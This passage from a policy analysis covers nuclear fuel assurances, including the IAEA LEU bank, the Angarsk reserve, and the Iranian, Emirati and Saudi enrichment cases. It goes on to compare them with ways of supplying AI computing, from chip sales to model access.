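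The IAEA tested part of the route when it stocked the bank. The French company Orano sent its cylinders by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train to Oskemen. The trip took more than four weeks, which is tolerable because reactors refuel so rarely.

### The missing fuel factory

The train takes the cylinders to a fabrication plant. The customer has to find a plant that can make assemblies that fit its reactor. If the company that normally makes them belongs to the supplier that has cut the customer off, the customer can't use the LEU until another company can make the same assemblies. This is why Iran still depends on Russia for Bushehr's fuel, even though it has plenty of enriched uranium.

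NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* reports that some supporters and some early critics wanted the bank to include fabrication. Others replied that there are too many types of fuel to stock them all, whereas most of the world's reactors can use LEU once it is made into the right assemblies. Rauf, who coordinated the IAEA's work on the bank from 2003 to 2012, added that fabrication does not give a country the means to make bomb material, so enrichment had to come first. This order makes sense for governments worried about weapons, but it does not help a customer whose reactor has run out of fuel.

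### Whether the uranium's sellers have a veto

Governments that export uranium often reserve the right to approve any later transfer, a condition known in the trade as a flag. A flag on the bank's LEU would have given the exporting country a veto over its release, even if that country had caused the disruption.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the IAEA, said in 2009 that the agency would buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later argued that the agency would still need their consent for each release, but its secretariat rejected this.

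The model supply agreement leaves some doubt about whether exporters can veto a release, because it makes the LEU subject to whatever conditions the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the countries that produced or processed the uranium. In a 2012 internal note, the secretariat interpreted such conditions in line with the agency's statute and the Board's criteria, which give exporters no veto. Rauf agrees. No exporter has yet had occasion to challenge this interpretation, because the IAEA has never tried to release any uranium.

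### Thirteen years from offer to operation

The bank began with a private offer in September 2006, when Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), told the IAEA that NTI would contribute $50 million. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to NTI, who set two conditions. The IAEA had to approve the bank, and governments had to contribute another $100 million, because Buffett wanted them to do more than express support. He set a deadline of two years and later extended it three times, by a year each time.

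NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank* lists the governments' pledges:

| Donor | Pledge | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $49.54 million | December 2007 |
| Norway | $5 million | February 2008 |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million | August 2008 |
| European Union | Up to €24.4 million (about $32 million) | December 2008 |
| Kuwait | $10 million | March 2009 |

Together they came to about $106 million. The Board took another 21 months to approve the bank, partly because some developing countries suspected it was a plan to limit their right to enrich uranium. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, also found several inadequacies in the IAEA's reports on this bank and the Russian reserve, and urged the Board to have them clarified before endorsing either.

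On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. It had approved the Russian reserve a year earlier by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions. Support grew partly because of American lobbying and partly because the Board's membership had changed. Horner's record of the two votes shows that none of the eight earlier opponents voted for the IAEA's bank. Three had left the Board, four abstained and one, Pakistan, was absent.

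Kazakhstan was the only country to offer a site. It had the necessary nuclear industry and had given up the Soviet weapons left on its territory. The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015, after almost three and a half years of negotiation. Rauf blames the long negotiation on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. He complained that year that the secretariat had not shown the Board detailed financial plans for what would be the agency's largest purchase, and that the donors had not insisted on seeing them.

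The store opened in August 2017, and the IAEA signed contracts for the uranium in 2018. Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, when the bank began operating. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered another 28 on 10 December, after sending Kazakh uranium to Russia for enrichment. In 2010 the secretariat had expected $150 million to pay for 60 to 80 tonnes, so the money bought more uranium than planned. The original pledges should also cover the estimated running costs until 2036, which include periodically recertifying the cylinders so that they remain fit for international transport.

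### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia was much quicker. It proposed a reserve in September 2007 and had filled it by the end of November 2010, according to Anton Khlopkov's study in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), which Yury Yudin edited for the UN. The agreement with the IAEA took effect in January 2011. Russia already had the uranium and the enrichment plants, and it paid for everything itself. Setting up the store in the Siberian city of Angarsk cost only about $1 million. The uranium in it was worth about $300 million in early 2011.

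The reserve holds 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, with at least a third at the highest level. Russia described it as two full loads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. By the IAEA's measure for its own bank, it would be one and a third full loads, or four partial reloads.

The rules for release are similar to those in Kazakhstan, though somewhat easier to meet. A customer must have lost its supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, and the IAEA accepts its claim if there is some evidence for it and no clear evidence against it. Khlopkov lists no requirement to try every other source first. The customer pays the average spot market price for the month before the request.

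The Director General can order a delivery without asking the Board or Russia. Russia has agreed to issue the export licences and bring the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and almost immediately to the customer. The agency wanted the handover at the port so it would not be liable for an accident on the way.

Russia has therefore given up its legal veto, but the uranium is still on Russian soil. If another supplier had caused the disruption, Russia would have good reason to deliver, because it could win a customer. If Russia had caused it, the customer would have to rely on Russia to keep its promise to the IAEA while withholding the fuel it had contracted to supply. The bank in Kazakhstan offers better protection in that case, although one of its two transit routes runs through Russia.

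### The American reserve and the British guarantee

The United States launched the American Assured Fuel Supply in August 2011. It is a national reserve, and the IAEA lists it separately from the schemes it has approved. Customers therefore depend on the American government, so the reserve is of limited use to a country that has poor relations with the United States.

Britain's scheme, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, is designed to prevent supply interruptions. The Board approved it in March 2011 by 26 votes to none, with eight abstentions (AFP, *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal*, 2011). Its backers saw it as a layer of protection between the commercial market and a physical reserve.

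The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains a model agreement that the supplier's government, the customer's government and the IAEA sign alongside an ordinary enrichment contract. The supplier's government issues an export licence and promises not to block deliveries "so far as it is able". It may revoke or suspend the licence only if its international obligations or its published export standards require this. It must suspend the licence whenever the Director General cannot confirm that the customer's country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and meets safeguards conditions like the bank's.

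These exceptions weaken the promise considerably. The export standards include the supplier's own laws, and the model text does not limit these to the laws in force at signing. A government could therefore stop deliveries by tightening its rules, without breaking the agreement. The agreement also lasts at most three years, while a reactor runs for decades.

The British text includes a kind of take-back. The supplier's government may demand the return of the LEU, and of any nuclear material produced from it, including plutonium, if the customer breaks its undertakings or if the government withdraws the licence on permitted grounds. This right continues after the agreement expires. It would be hard to enforce, since the customer would be in open dispute with its supplier. There is no public record of even the routine returns that Russia and Iran agreed for Bushehr.

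| Scheme | Owner of the uranium | Size | Trigger | Who could stop delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | IAEA | 90 tonnes | Exceptional disruption, with no other source | Director General, by finding the criteria unmet |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia, until the handover at port | 120 tonnes | Disruption for neither technical nor commercial reasons | Director General; Russia only by breaking its agreement |
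| American Assured Fuel Supply | United States | A national stock | Disruption of supply | US government |
| Nuclear Fuel Assurance | The parties to the supply contract | No reserve | None; the promise applies from the start | Supplier's government, on the permitted grounds |

### Seven years without a customer

No one had requested any of the IAEA's uranium by August 2024, according to the plant's operator, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). There is no public record of a request since then, or of any release from Angarsk.

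The bank attracted attention in May 2026, when Kazakhstan told the IAEA that it was willing to take Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The bank could not accept the material because its legal framework covers only LEU for reactors. According to The Times of Central Asia, storing the Iranian uranium would require new agreements and probably a separate building.

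The bank's founders were prepared for the possibility that it might have no customers. Laura Holgate, who worked on the proposal at NTI, said that "no one loses if the LEU is not used". On this view, the bank succeeds if a country feels safe enough to rely on imports and then never has trouble importing. The IAEA's secretariat also expected countries to use the bank only rarely.

Fuel banks would also go unused if the market had already solved the problem. When the Board approved the Angarsk reserve, it noted that "the good operation of the market already provides assurances of supply". Harvey thought in 2010 that few countries, or none, might sign up for that reserve. A working group of the World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, wanted any guarantee of supply to come through existing companies. In 2015, according to Rauf, the world could enrich more uranium than its reactors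 needed. When several sellers have spare capacity, a customer that loses one can buy from another, and then no longer qualifies for the bank.

The lack of requests doesn't show which of these views is right, but the bank's rules suggest that it could rarely be used. A customer would need a clean safeguards record, and every seller of LEU would have to be refusing to deal with it anyway. It would also need a company willing to fabricate its fuel and a transit country willing to let the uranium through. A boycott by every LEU seller would probably deter the fabricators too.

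For example, the bank could not have helped Iran when Russia was holding back the first load of fuel for the Bushehr reactor, even if it had existed then. Iran's safeguards record was before the Board, only Russia could make the fuel assemblies, and the reactor was unfinished.

The bank is cheap to keep. LEU does not deteriorate, so the IAEA could still sell it if it ever closed the bank, whereas AI chips soon become obsolete as newer ones appear. Keeping the uranium unused mainly costs storage and administration, plus whatever else the donors might have done with the money. But because donors funded the bank, no customer has had to pay for its protection, which makes it hard to tell how much customers value it.

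A country that fears a cut-off can also keep its own reserve, as Iran arranged to do for Bushehr. With finished assemblies stored beside the reactor, it can refuel without a fabricator, a transit agreement or anyone's permission. At the 2011 valuation of the Angarsk reserve, the LEU for one reload would cost about $75 million, excluding fabrication. That is a lot for a poor country to tie up in stored fuel, but far less than an enrichment plant costs. For countries that can afford it, their own stock is better protection than the bank. The bank's only remaining advantage would be political, if its existence made any government less inclined to build centrifuges.

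## Did assured fuel persuade states to forgo enrichment?

Suppliers hope that a government that trusts its fuel supply will not build an enrichment plant. Two early failures damaged that trust. India lost its American fuel after US law changed. Iran bought a share in an enrichment plant in France but received no uranium from it. Advocates of national enrichment still cite both cases.

### Tarapur and the American law of 1978

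India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, has two American reactors that run on LEU. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply the fuel for 30 years and India was to use no other. India accepted safeguards at Tarapur but not at every other nuclear site it had. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

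Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities before they could buy American reactor fuel. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing agreement. President Carter pushed through one more shipment in 1980, against the advice of the American nuclear regulator, and the Senate came within two votes of blocking it. In 1982 the American and Indian governments agreed that France would take over the supply.

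India replaced the American fuel with other imports rather than building an enrichment plant to produce it. It bought from France until 1993, when France also began to insist on full safeguards, and later from China and Russia. Most of India's other power reactors use natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. India later built a small enrichment plant near Mysore, but it mainly served the naval programme.

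The fuel cut-off therefore neither closed Tarapur nor made India accept the safeguards. The United States had good reason to stop supply, because India had used peaceful assistance to make a bomb. But other customers could see that a 30-year promise had lasted only until the supplier's legislature changed the law. Britain's model guarantee of 2011 leaves customers exposed to the same risk. Governments that rent computing face a similar one, because cloud companies must obey new laws in their home countries.

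### Eurodif and Iran's missing uranium

Eurodif was a consortium that enriched uranium in southern France. Belgium, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded it, and Sweden sold its 10% share to Iran in 1974, according to *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025). Iran lent Eurodif $1 billion, and later another $180 million, in return for a contract to receive enriched uranium.

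After the 1979 revolution, Iran stopped its payments and asked for its loan back. It later also demanded uranium, which France refused to deliver. Years of litigation followed. In November 1986, a week after gunmen murdered Georges Besse, who had long run Eurodif, France agreed to repay Iran. Nephew and Clawson say the killers acknowledged acting at Iran's behest. France finally paid in 1991.

Iranian officials blame American pressure on France for the loss of the uranium, and say they can never again rely entirely on foreign suppliers. But the revolutionary government itself decided to stop paying, so this is a less clear case of a supplier's bad faith than Iran suggests. Even so, Iran owned a tenth of Eurodif and could not get any uranium from it, which showed that a shareholder has little control over a plant in another country.

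Iran began work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, during the Eurodif dispute, using designs from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had stolen them from the European company Urenco. Eurodif had given Iran a real grievance, but a wish to replace the Eurodif uranium does not explain this programme well. Iran had no working power reactor to fuel, and it hid its enrichment work from the IAEA until an opposition group exposed the Natanz plant in 2002. A country that only wanted a secure supply of reactor fuel had no need for secrecy, although Iran could argue that the United States would have obstructed an open programme. The programme probably had other causes as well, including the war with Iraq.

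### The argument over Article IV

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters guarantee fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also wanted exporters to refuse to sell the technology to any country that did not already have a working plant. Many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, saw this as an attempt to take away a right the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had given them.

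Article IV refers to the "production" of nuclear energy as well as its use, and these governments read it as covering the production of fuel. They also objected to a second division between countries. The treaty already allowed only five states to have nuclear weapons, and under the fuel-assurance proposals a slightly larger group would keep its enrichment plants while everyone else bought fuel from it. Calling an assurance voluntary did not help much, because once a fuel bank existed, suppliers could treat any country that still wanted its own plant as suspect.

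Supporters of fuel assurances replied that an extra source of fuel takes nothing away from anyone. The United States also maintained that Article IV doesn't oblige suppliers to sell enrichment technology. Both points are reasonable, but neither answered the objection to Bush's proposal, which asked customers to give up enrichment.

The rules of the IAEA's reserve in Kazakhstan dropped that condition. In January 2010 the agency's secretariat told members in written answers, quoted in NTI's history of the bank, that the right to establish or expand national fuel production "should remain intact" and that a country would not have to surrender it to receive LEU. According to Rauf, when the Board of Governors approved the bank that December, the board and the agency's members emphasised that the new supply options would supplement Article IV rights and leave countries' fuel-cycle choices open.

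Even so, Hamad Alkaabi, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador to the IAEA, told NTI that earlier proposals requiring states to renounce enrichment might have left some "mistrust". His government hoped that support from a Middle Eastern country with a nuclear energy programme would help counter it.

The bank might not have won approval without the concession, but the concession also lets a country draw on the bank while building its own enrichment plant. The bank can weaken one motive for enrichment, but it cannot secure a commitment to forgo enrichment in return. Governments that wanted such a commitment had to negotiate it with each country separately.

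### What the United Arab Emirates gave up

American companies may export reactors and fuel only to countries that have signed a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to forgo enrichment and reprocessing permanently. American officials call this promise the gold standard. Members of Congress often use the term to include stronger IAEA inspections as well, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

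The Emirates announced the policy in 2008, more than two years before the IAEA approved its fuel bank and 11 years before the bank opened, so the bank cannot explain the decision. The Emirates relied instead on the ordinary market. In 2012 their nuclear company signed contracts with six suppliers for uranium, conversion and enrichment, so that no single government could easily stop the reactors. Assured fuel did contribute in this sense, because a country without confidence in the market would have been unwise to promise not to enrich.

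But the Emirates also gave up little by forgoing enrichment. They had no centrifuges or enrichment industry to protect and, at the time, no reactors. They wanted to build quickly and chose South Korean reactors containing American technology, so they needed Washington's consent. They also depended heavily on the United States for their defence. Renouncing enrichment made it much easier to get the reactors and American goodwill.

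The promise came with some protection. In a minute to the agreement, the United States committed to giving the Emirates terms no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of them got a better deal, the Emirates could ask to renegotiate. The Emirates evidently cared as much about equal treatment as about fuel.

### Saudi Arabia's terms in 2026

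Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade and refused the Emirates' terms. The two countries signed an agreement in July 2026 that leaves open the possibility of enrichment on Saudi soil. The Arms Control Association has examined the text, but two letters on how to implement it remain secret.

The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment, starting when the agreement takes effect. If both governments then agree in writing, a plant in Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium up to 5%. A second study could lead them to raise the limit to 20%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

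Press reports describe the likely plant as a "black box" that Americans would build and run without giving Saudis access to the centrifuges. The United States has never provided enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in this form. The Arms Control Association points out that information could leak through the joint study, through the Saudi nuclear regulator or through the declarations Saudi Arabia must make to the IAEA. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant if relations broke down. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommends against an American-built plant, after ten years Saudi Arabia could pursue its own enrichment or find another supplier.

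The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which 144 countries have ratified. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to places where a government has declared no nuclear activity. Under the bilateral arrangement that replaces it, inspectors can visit sites of American-Saudi cooperation with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if already on site. They could not insist on seeing an undeclared site elsewhere, or a workshop that develops centrifuges without using uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). This matters because a secret plant is the main danger once a country knows how to enrich.

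The Saudi position does not seem to stem from insecurity about fuel. The kingdom has no power reactors yet and has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two. Russia's Rosatom tends to include lifetime fuel supply in its contracts. In 2023 the Saudi energy minister said he wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export. The kingdom hopes to use its own uranium, but a joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described mining its known deposits as "severely uneconomic". In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave a different reason for interest in nuclear technology, saying that Saudi Arabia would develop a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

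The agreement has advantages for the United States. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, lists commercial opportunities and greater influence over the Saudi programme for the agreement's 30 years. Supporters also argue that Russia or China would otherwise provide the technology with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association doubts this, because neither has done so yet and both could earn more by selling fuel. That is a fair point, but Russia and China might be more willing to provide it if they had already lost the reactor contracts.

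On 1 December 2026, two Democratic senators expected a vote within days on their resolution to block the agreement, which they called "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). AGSI expected the agreement to take effect that month, although the next Congress could make it hard to carry out. President Trump has said that approval depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

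The Emirates can ask for the same terms, and the United States has already dropped its opposition to enrichment in South Korea, though it does not plan to transfer American technology there. American policy has changed, and allies can now get reactors without making the promise that the Emirates made. Fuel has not become enough harder to buy since 2009 to explain these changes.

### Iran turns down enrichment in Russia

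In late 2005 Russia offered Iran a share in a joint enrichment company on Russian soil. Iran would convert its uranium into gas at home and send the gas to Russia, which would enrich it and make the fuel. Iran would help finance and manage the company but would have no access to the centrifuges. The offer addressed Iran's stated need for fuel and kept the sensitive technology out of the country.

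Like Eurodif, Russia's plan would also have made Iran part-owner of a foreign plant whose host could refuse to deliver, and Russia already controlled the construction and fuel of the Bushehr reactor. Iran resumed centrifuge work at Natanz in January 2006. In February the two governments announced an agreement in principle, but Iran wanted to keep some enrichment at home, which Russia's plan required it to give up. In March the Iranian foreign ministry said the proposal was off the agenda. A month later Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5%.

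Russia later opened an international enrichment centre at Angarsk on similar lines. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia bought shares without getting access to the technology, and none of them gave up a centrifuge programme to join.

Iranian officials still describe domestic enrichment as a necessary backup for Russian fuel, according to Nephew and Clawson. This argument is weak for Bushehr because, as Hibbs (2014) noted in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*, Iranian enrichment cannot keep the reactor supplied without Russian cooperation.

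The argument is stronger for the small research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. After talks on supplying it with foreign fuel broke down in 2009 and 2010, Iran enriched uranium to 20% and learned to make the fuel itself. The lack of foreign fuel contributed to this enrichment, though Iran already had the centrifuges.

### A consortium, then free fuel

The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium, but only to 3.67%. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme well beyond the agreement's limits. On 31 May 2025, American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional enrichment consortium.

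Nephew and Clawson describe three ways to organise a consortium. Iran could pay for a share of a foreign plant and receive fuel, as it had tried to do with Eurodif. The members could divide the work, with Iran converting uranium into gas and another country enriching it. Or foreigners could run a black-box plant inside Iran. The first two would leave Iran without enrichment, a condition it had always refused. Under the third, Iran could seize the centrifuges, and even American inspectors on the site could become hostages. Nephew and Clawson conclude that a consortium would mainly help the parties save face. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that June, before anyone had agreed on a design.

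When talks resumed in February 2026, the United States offered Iran free fuel, but accounts differ on what it wanted in return. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said the two sides had discussed ten years without enrichment, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would have had to dismantle its enrichment plants permanently in exchange for fuel, an end to sanctions and American investment in a joint civil programme, according to Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said a few days before the last round of talks that the Americans were not asking for zero enrichment, according to Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026).

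Iran rejected the American offer of free fuel. By Witkoff's account, the Iranians called it "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that they only wanted to enrich. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, thinks he should have expected the refusal. Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right under Article IV of the NPT and had never accepted an agreement that set it at zero. It also had little reason to trust the United States, which had left the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with it and had joined in bombing Iran during the 2025 negotiations. Supplying American fuel would have required a 123 agreement, which Congress could block, and Witkoff gave no sign of having considered that requirement.

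Iran's own proposal was to pause enrichment for several years, then enrich uranium to as much as 20% for research reactors. Iran would not stockpile enriched gas. The plan allowed for up to 30 cascades of advanced centrifuges, based on a reactor-building programme that Davenport considers too ambitious. The existing Tehran reactor uses only 5 to 7 kg of 20% uranium a year, and Iran had enough fuel for seven or eight years. At about 42 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram, the reactor needs less than 300 SWU a year, so almost all the proposed capacity was for reactors that did not exist.

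So Witkoff had reason to doubt that Iran wanted enrichment only for fuel, but Iran also had reason to doubt that the fuel would arrive. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the last round of talks, before the negotiators had discussed verification in any detail.

The war has not settled the issue. Iran is not known to be enriching at any of its declared sites, which the strikes of 2025 and 2026 destroyed or disabled, according to JINSA's *How the MOU's Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal*. The June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran left the future of enrichment to further talks, according to the Arab Center Washington DC's *Iran’s Nuclear Leverage Survives the War*. In November Qatar and Pakistan were reportedly promoting a 3.67% enrichment limit, the same as in 2015, according to Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing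 Al Arabiya. Later that month Iran's foreign minister was open to an agreement on the existing enriched uranium only if it stayed in Iran and the terms reflected the country's needs, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026).

### What researchers have measured

Political scientists have mostly studied a related question, whether nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to seek weapons. In the statistical studies, each observation is usually one country in one year. Researchers compare how often countries with and without assistance start a weapons programme, adjusting for differences such as wealth and military threats.

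Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined transfers of the most sensitive materials and technology. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) covered ordinary civil assistance, using more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) examined nuclear energy programmes. Gibbons's *Supply to Deny* used case studies to examine what suppliers gained by attaching conditions to their help.

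| Study | What the country had | Outcome studied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Sensitive transfers, such as help with enrichment | Spread of nuclear weapons | More likely |
| Fuhrmann | Civil cooperation agreements | Starting a weapons programme or getting a weapon | More likely, especially under military threat |
| Miller | A nuclear energy programme | Seeking or getting a weapon | No significant increase |
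| Gibbons | Offers of assistance with conditions | Joining non-proliferation agreements | Offers helped to persuade countries |

Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings seem to contradict each other because Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements and Miller studied power programmes. A cooperation agreement may bring training, laboratories and a research reactor to a country that never builds a power station. India used that kind of help to build its first bomb. Miller accepts that a power programme also improves a country's technical ability, but argues that its political effects discourage weapons development, because outsiders are more likely to detect a secret weapons effort and sanctions do more damage to a country that needs foreign fuel and parts.

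It is also hard to tell whether assistance causes the outcomes in Fuhrmann's data. A threatened country may want both a bomb and nuclear help from a powerful friend. Fuhrmann also found that suppliers use civil assistance to strengthen allies and to win over the enemies of their enemies, so recipients are not randomly selected. Statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

Miller's result is the most encouraging for a fuel supplier, because fuel for a power reactor makes the customer dependent without giving it enrichment technology. Kroenig's result is the most relevant to the Saudi agreement, which could lead to an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. A black-box plant would be safer than the transfers he studied if the customer could not learn how its technology worked.

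Gibbons adds that offering nuclear assistance helped bring states into non-proliferation agreements, a benefit that counts of weapons programmes can miss. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made assistance conditional on joining such agreements, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined the treaty partly to get Western technology. But suppliers can insist on conditions only while customers want what they are selling. Egypt now buys from Russia and China and has not accepted the Additional Protocol.

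None of these studies compares countries that had assured fuel with similar countries that lacked it, and none measures decisions about enrichment plants directly. A proper test would be difficult because few countries have seriously considered such a plant, and those that did differed in many other ways. The case for fuel assurances therefore depends mostly on evidence from individual countries, where the effects of assured fuel, cost and political pressure are hard to separate.

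### Fuel, cost and pressure

Cost is enough to explain most restraint. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor takes about 20 tonnes of LEU a year, and each kilogram at 4.5% requires about 6.9 SWU. By comparison, a bomb takes about 25 kg of uranium at 90%, the quantity that Davenport gives, at about 208 SWU per kilogram:

one year's reactor fuel: 20,000 kg × 6.9 = 138,000 SWU

one bomb: 25 kg × 208 = 5,200 SWU

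A country with one reactor would need a large enrichment plant to supply it. The plant would save the country at most about $75 million a year, the price of the LEU it would otherwise buy, and the country would still have to pay for uranium and for running the plant. Few governments would make that investment to save money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, by a think tank's count, only 14 countries enrich uranium, nine of which have nuclear weapons.

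The same figures show why a small plant is suspicious. Iran's early centrifuges each produced at most about one SWU a year. In a year, the 3,000 at Natanz in early 2008 could supply about 2% of a reactor's annual fuel or more than half the highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Even the 50,000 centrifuges that Iran's nuclear chief wanted would have supplied little more than a third of a reactor's annual fuel. A plant big enough to fuel one reactor could make material for about 26 bombs a year.

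Cost will restrain buyers of AI chips less than it restrains states considering enrichment, because a government can start with a small cluster and get useful work from it without having to build a very large plant.

Political pressure explains some of the cases that cost does not. In 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened their wider relationship, including the security ties South Korea relied on. South Korea had access to foreign reactor fuel before and after, so fuel cannot account for the change. A similar but milder dependence on the United States probably contributed to the Emirates' promise. In Iran, offers of fuel neither limited nor stopped enrichment. Sanctions and negotiation limited it for a few years, and bombing stopped it at the known sites.

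Pressure has a weakness too, because the government applying it usually has other goals. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, found that American policy makers often failed to put non-proliferation first when the circumstances called for it. The Saudi agreement looks like a recent example, with American business interests and regional diplomacy weighing against the gold standard.

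Assured fuel therefore plays a supporting role. Reliable imports let a country do without enrichment, and a serious supply failure gives its government a public argument for building an enrichment plant. But better assurances have not dissuaded governments that wanted enrichment for status, security or a weapons option. Iran turned down a share in a Russian plant, continued enriching after the IAEA's fuel bank opened and refused free fuel.

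Timing may matter more than the generosity of the offer. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal for the United States to "buy out" allies' sensitive nuclear programmes with political, economic and military assistance. The offer would have to come early, before the country had built anything expensive to give up. The Emirates had no nuclear industry when they accepted their terms. Iran had spent about 20 years developing centrifuges by the time Russia made its offer, and scientists, officials and national pride all depended on keeping them.

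## Renting computing instead of selling chips: the forms and the proposals

Iran had long been working on centrifuges when Russia made its offer. Few governments have invested in AI computing for that long, so American officials and companies are making their offers at a better time. These offers range from shipping chips to sending answers over the internet, and they differ mainly in how much of the technology the supplier keeps.

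### Four forms of supply

A supplier keeps the least control when it sells chips outright. The buyer puts them in its own building and decides what they run. The seller can refuse to deliver the next generation, but the chips already delivered keep working. O'Keefe mentions on-chip mechanisms that might block certain risky uses after export, though he treats this as speculative.

HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned to buy chips on roughly these terms. In May 2025 it announced an agreement with Nvidia for a first delivery of 18,000 chips, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025). The chips would go to a 500-megawatt site that HUMAIN would operate itself. Saudi officials described the site as a sovereign asset for training national models.

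With a supplier-run data centre, the chips still go to the customer's country, but a foreign company operates them. The customer typically provides the land and buildings, and may pay for everything. The operator decides who can log in and keeps records of what users do. In a crisis the host government could seize the machines, just as Turkey could seize the reactors that Russia is building there and plans to own and run.

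When a supplier rents out raw computing from its own country, the customer never physically holds the chips. The customer connects over a network, loads its own software and data, and can train a model from scratch. But by the time the contract ends, it may have downloaded the weights of any model it trained.

Model access withholds the weights as well. The supplier trains the model, runs it on its own chips and returns only the answers.

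This order only roughly tracks risk, because where the chips are and what the customer may do with them are separate matters. An Emirati ministry using ChatGPT from a data centre in Abu Dhabi would see only the model's answers, but its government could physically reach the chips and probably the weights. A company that rents raw computing in Virginia has no physical access to the chips but can take away a complete model. If the worry is dangerous models rather than stolen hardware, the Virginia contract may be riskier.

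### If a chip is a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues compare computing with uranium in an appendix. Their diagram sets the mining and enrichment of uranium beside the manufacture of chips and the training of models, with chips in the place of uranium as the scarce input. They correct this comparison in a footnote. Chips do the processing and data is the material they process, so a single chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

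The footnote's comparison of chips to centrifuges is more accurate than the comparison to uranium, since a chip isn't used up by the work it does and can train one model after another. It implies that selling chips is like exporting the equipment that fuel suppliers have tried hardest to hold back, whereas exporting uranium under safeguards is ordinary trade.

Sastry and colleagues use the comparison to argue for monitoring. Governments and inspectors keep account of nuclear material from the mine onwards, and the authors think something similar could follow AI chips from the factory to the data centre. They do not discuss supplying fuel. But their footnote can be extended to each form of supply, as an analysis of what the customer receives:

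| Form of supply | Nearest nuclear arrangement | What the customer can keep | Where the comparison strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Sale of centrifuges | The equipment | Chips have far more civilian uses and soon become obsolete |
| Supplier-run data centre in the customer's country | "Black box" enrichment plant on the customer's soil | Whatever the operator releases, or the equipment if it seizes the site | The same building can train models or only run them |
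| Raw compute rental | Enrichment for a customer who takes the product home | Trained weights | The customer controls the process and can copy the product |
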